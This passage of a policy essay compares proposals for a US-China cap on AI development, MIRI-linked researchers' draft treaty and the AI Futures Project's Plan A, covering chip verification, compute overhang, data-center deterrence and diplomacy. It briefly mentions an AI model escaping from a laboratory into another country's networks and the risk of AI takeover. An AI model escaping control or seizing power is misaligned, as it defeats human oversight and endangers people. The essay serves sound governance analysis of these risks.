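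Under the 16-chip rule, someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in nine days, but would need about two and a half years to break the upper threshold of 10^24. These times assume 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed.

Better algorithms would gradually make this rule ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued during the cap, the same 16 chips could do more each year.

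| Years of unrestricted research | FLOP needed for what takes 10^24 today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 11 days |

A few months later the compute requirement would drop below the monitoring threshold as well. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

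For this reason the agreement restricts research as well as chips. Governments would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade verification, with exemptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on secret projects. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. These checks are much weaker than the checks on chips, because a researcher developing an idea in private is harder to detect than a large cluster, which needs a building and a power supply.

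### Plan A's timetable

Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story. Scott Alexander, a contributor, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Axios reported in *First look* (2026), when Plan A was released, that its aim is to slow superintelligence down so that the world is ready for it.

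| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | AI dominates the US presidential election, and the new president seeks a deal with China |
| About 2030 | Both countries declare their chips, accept inspections and pause training |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops at the level of top human experts |
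| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI they trust, and superintelligence follows |

The two countries would start by locating advanced AI chips. Only a few companies design or make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Governments would trace older chips through customer records and large data centers' electricity use. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips to sites the other could inspect.

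During the initial pause, chips could run finished models but not train new ones. *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary of the plan, calls the likely method inference-only verification. When a company trains a model, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights. Running a finished model requires much less communication between distant groups of chips, so inspectors could restrict the connections enough to prevent large-scale training. They could also copy the traffic on the cables and rerun a sample of customers' requests on a trusted machine. If the answers matched but accounted for only 80 percent of the work the chips could have done, the company would have to explain the other 20 percent.

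Running a model is not entirely separate from training it. During a pause, a company could collect the model's attempts at difficult tasks while appearing to serve customers, then use them for reinforcement learning afterward.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes a rule that would require companies, once training resumed, to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. Conversations with customers would stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, see what values a company was training into its models, and build on one another's safety research. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up, so that no small group controls the strongest AI.

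Open research would also spread ways to make AI more capable. Plan A tries to limit this by getting most of its progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a rival would need chips to copy a large training run. Plan A would have no world regulator. The AI Futures Project stresses in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that each country would regulate its own companies.

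Verification would cost little compared with the data centers. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, the initial equipment would cost several billion dollars, and verification would later add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. But Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop.

### How much time each plan would buy

| Arrangement | Estimate by | Time bought |
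|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Scher and colleagues | About 6 months |
| United States alone | AI Futures Project | About a year |
| United States and China, with no global enforcement | Scher and colleagues | About 2 years |
| Plan A | AI Futures Project | 10 years |
| Global halt | Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades |

The first three estimates are for how long the next developer would need to reach today's frontier, while Plan A's ten-year figure is for the delay to superintelligence. That delay would be ten years only if both governments kept the agreement and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as the AI Futures Project forecasts.

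Scher and colleagues want a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would lift the limits only after alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that the methods worked. The AI Futures Project doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade without help from AI. It wants AI at the level of top human experts to do much of the research, so Plan A lets capabilities rise before stopping them.

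The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a deal to last indefinitely. Alexander points to arms control, where the United States and Russia let their last major nuclear treaty expire in 2026 and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, who appears to be one of Plan A's writers, gives the deal about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or seriously weakening before 2040.

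If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 7 percent a year. A deal meant to last ten years would then last 7.2 years on average, and one meant to last thirty would last 12.6, which is longer but not three times as long. MIRI's draft might fail at a different rate, because countries would give up more of AI's economic benefits under it but have less new technology to fight over.

### Hidden chips and countries outside the deal

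The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss would be enough for a secret research project. According to the same LessWrong comment, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power a leading company had before the deal. The formula used earlier for a capped American company implies that a thirtyfold cut slows research about fifteenfold. A year's work at a leading company would take the secret project about 15 years, which fits Alexander's figure of more than a decade. The commenter puts the chance of the project reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent.

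The project could move faster by copying published research, and it could start with more chips than expected. Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggled chips in China made up about 3 percent of all AI computing power shipped since 2022, twice the 1.5 percent that Plan A expects inspectors to miss in total. Inspectors would find some of the smuggled chips, and the rest would be a smaller share of the world's chips by 2030. But Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled is very rough, and with the total so uncertain, inspectors could hardly be sure they had found 98.5 percent of it.

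Countries outside the deal create a similar problem openly. Scher and colleagues expect the closest competitor outside the US and China to catch up in a couple of years if the two governments don't enforce the limits globally. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses. Countries that refused would face export controls and sanctions, escalating to disruption of their AI projects. Plan A offers other countries data centers, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. These offers might attract most governments, but a country that believed it could build superintelligence first would have less reason to accept.

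### When chips pile up during a cap

Factories may keep adding chips while the cap is in force, so a country that leaves the deal could have more chips than when the deal began. This unused capacity, called an overhang, could allow a sudden jump.

Suppose AI is about to start improving itself and would need 12 months to reach superintelligence. Two countries impose a cap, but their stock of chips triples every year. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes this progress to superintelligence about five times faster. The table shows the result if both countries drop the cap at the same time, not counting any chips they add afterward.

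| Length of cap | Chips compared with the start | Length of the climb afterward | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 5.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 3 years | 27 times | 5 weeks | 25 months |
| 5 years | 243 times | 8 days | 48 months |

The overhang can shorten a 12-month climb by at most 12 months, so most of the delay from a long cap remains. The greater loss is that people have days instead of months to notice and correct mistakes while AI is at its most dangerous.

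In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson applies this objection to Plan A, where computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal failed in 2033, AI progress would be 25 times faster, so a year's progress would take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, progress would be about 600 times faster, and a year's worth would take less than a day. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt such rapid development. A government that feared a rival was about to start might go first.

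More chips would make the climb faster only if computing power is what limits research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed amount of time, such as waiting a week for an experiment's result. If such steps made up only a tenth of the 12 months, the climb would take at least 36 days, however many chips a country had. But AI might find ways to avoid some of these steps.

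A jump also requires that the unused chips be available for training. If inspectors have physically limited the connections between them, a country might need weeks or months to undo the changes. A jump is less likely if the cap also limits chip production, or if the ceiling on capability rises along with the number of chips. It is more likely if one side can drop every limit at once and use methods that researchers have published but regulators have banned. Plan A would build up a stock of these methods, because it requires companies to publish their algorithms even when the participating countries forbid anyone to use them. MIRI's draft would restrict research, which would leave fewer such methods to use, but it lets governments keep their chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a country might therefore break out quickly. They add that if governments destroyed the chips and the chip factories,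 rebuilding them could take a decade or more.

How much an overhang matters also depends on the danger without a deal. Davidson notes that if runaway progress would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster hardly raises the risk. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented runaway progress, the overhang could create a new danger.

### Plan A's threat to destroy the chips

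Plan A would let each side destroy the other's computing power, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. In the scenario, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the other country. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it could withhold the messages and destroy the data centers, and the United States would do the same to China. Both would be left with only the chips they had kept in storage since before the deal, so neither could use the overhang.

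One weakness is that inspectors might need several days to confirm a violation. That would be too late if the climb took less than a day, but might be soon enough if it took 36 days. A cheater could also copy its new model and methods to a safe place before losing its data centers, or send troops to defend the centers.

Davidson worries more that if one country cheated, the other wouldn't carry out its threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Here, a country must be willing to attack first and lose its own data centers in return. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040. By Davidson's figures, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much after both sides had used their weapons. Carrying out the threat would ruin China's own AI industry and weaken its position in the race that followed.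 Both countries might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI could make the decision automatically as the overhang grows. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy without anyone approving it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman argues that exposed data centers would tempt a country to attack first or seize them in a crisis. Countries can build nuclear forces to survive a first strike, but Plan A deliberately makes data centers easy to destroy.

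Davidson leans toward stopping the building of chips and data centers at first and letting algorithms improve slowly, though he isn't sure this is safer overall than the reverse. Governments could switch to building more chips later if that proved safer, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centers they had already built. But better algorithms are easier for hidden projects to copy, and larger models that reason in readable language may be safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

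### What the two governments have done

The talks in 2026 covered much less than either plan. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help if a model escaped from one country's laboratory into the other's networks, and it could reduce the risk of a false alarm under a later agreement. But the channel gives neither side a way to count the other's chips or inspect its training runs.

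Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even if it were put in writing, the agreement would restrict how armies use AI without limiting how fast companies develop it.

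China's published positions support international rules but not a cap. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and supports United Nations discussions about an international body to govern AI. It also says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

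These positions allow for joint safety rules, but they would be hard to reconcile with limits that preserved an American lead or with the American chip controls that took effect on November 19. A common ceiling that let China catch up would fit them better, but the United States would have more to lose from it.

### Whether American restraint would bring China in

In Plan A, the American president responds to the race by proposing joint rules. By late July, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones.

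But one of the main arguments that China would sign suggests the opposite order. Alexander expects China to accept partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The AI Futures Project similarly wrote, in reply to a critic, that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal. If so, every month of lead the United States gives up weakens China's reason to sign. In Gan's model of copying, two years at half speed reduced a six-month American lead to less than a month, and a Chinese government that close to catching up might prefer to keep going.

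Alexander thinks Chinese leaders may have another motive, the worry that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps threatening human survival. If so, American restraint could be useful evidence to them, because a government that slows its own companies at great cost probably believes its warnings and is harder to accuse of inventing a danger to hold China back.

One country's restraint can help start an agreement, but it doesn't ensure that the other side follows or keeps its word, as two Cold War cases show. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, and within three years it and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same, but the United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in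 1987.

A limited slowdown would preserve both motives. American companies could slow only as much as their lead allowed, while the US government offered China a deal and said when it would let the companies speed up again. This would gain less time than a deep cap if China refused, but China would still have an American lead to worry about.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the post to which the AI Futures Project was replying, doubts that China would see itself as losing. The United States may be eight months ahead in AI, but China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries, and its leaders may not believe that a gap of a few months could decide anything. The AI Futures Project concedes that this would weaken its case that China would want a deal, but thinks the United States would be more interested if China were catching up. That is a fair reply, but a deal requires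 both governments to want it at the same time.

The United States and China may also want incompatible terms. In thezvi's survey of the debate, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one critic says China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a permanent American lead. Another says the United States will insist on staying ahead. thezvi takes this objection seriously and thinks there may be no terms both would accept today. But thezvi also notes that governments have often made concessions that looked impossible until they signed, and that both countries would gain a lot from a deal that prevented a disaster.

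MIRI openly gives up the American technological lead in its draft. Under Plan A, the American share of usable computing power would fall to 35 percent by 2040 and China's would rise to 20 percent, according to Davidson. If the deal then collapsed without anyone destroying the data centers, China would be in a much stronger position than today. Davidson thinks Plan A's reduction in the risk of an AI takeover outweighs this drawback.

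### Why critics find Plan A unrealistic

Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. thezvi thinks they are wrong but agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because its costs would be large. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligent AI would be nearly all-powerful.

Others accept that the technology could work but doubt the politics. Kyle Corbitt, quoted in thezvi's survey, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in Canada on the grounds that the country is an easy target. Friedman similarly objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. thezvi expects the economic benefits to make persuading the host countries easier than it sounds. A commenter on the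 AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if US voters became frightened enough to support such a deal, a president might take over the AI companies instead, which would be easier to explain in an election.

The critical post on the deal also objects that Plan A has detailed rules for destroying data centers but almost none for settling disagreements. In one episode, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The critic doubts that either country would give the other so much power over its economy without a better procedure. The AI Futures Project replies that it considered adding more structure, would welcome a better design, and thinks transparency with improvised bargaining would still be safer than the current race.

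Privacy is another obstacle. Inspectors who can copy the traffic in data centers might also read what people ask AI, and governments could keep the equipment to do so. According to the same post, only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide would come with a guarantee under Plan A that companies keep no records. The AI Futures Project says the plan would still work with far more private use, and argues that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret. Alexander answers the broader charge that regulating chips means a surveillance state in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he recalls a Washington insider's frustration with technology people who think only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary rules.

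Some people who fear superintelligence think Plan A is too permissive. Nate Soares of MIRI calls it the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers and continue anyway. He hopes an attempt at Plan A would produce enough evidence of danger to make governments choose a complete shutdown.

Plan A gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will do something like what it proposes. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe if they did. Marius Hobbhahn, an early reader, at first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, but later decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem more than a fault in the plan.

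Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about superintelligence choose warning signs now, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extremely severe pandemic. They would agree to consider a slowdown if enough of the signs occurred by a certain date. Skeptics could accept because they expect the signs never to appear. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, since AI developers have already passed many earlier warning signs with little hesitation.
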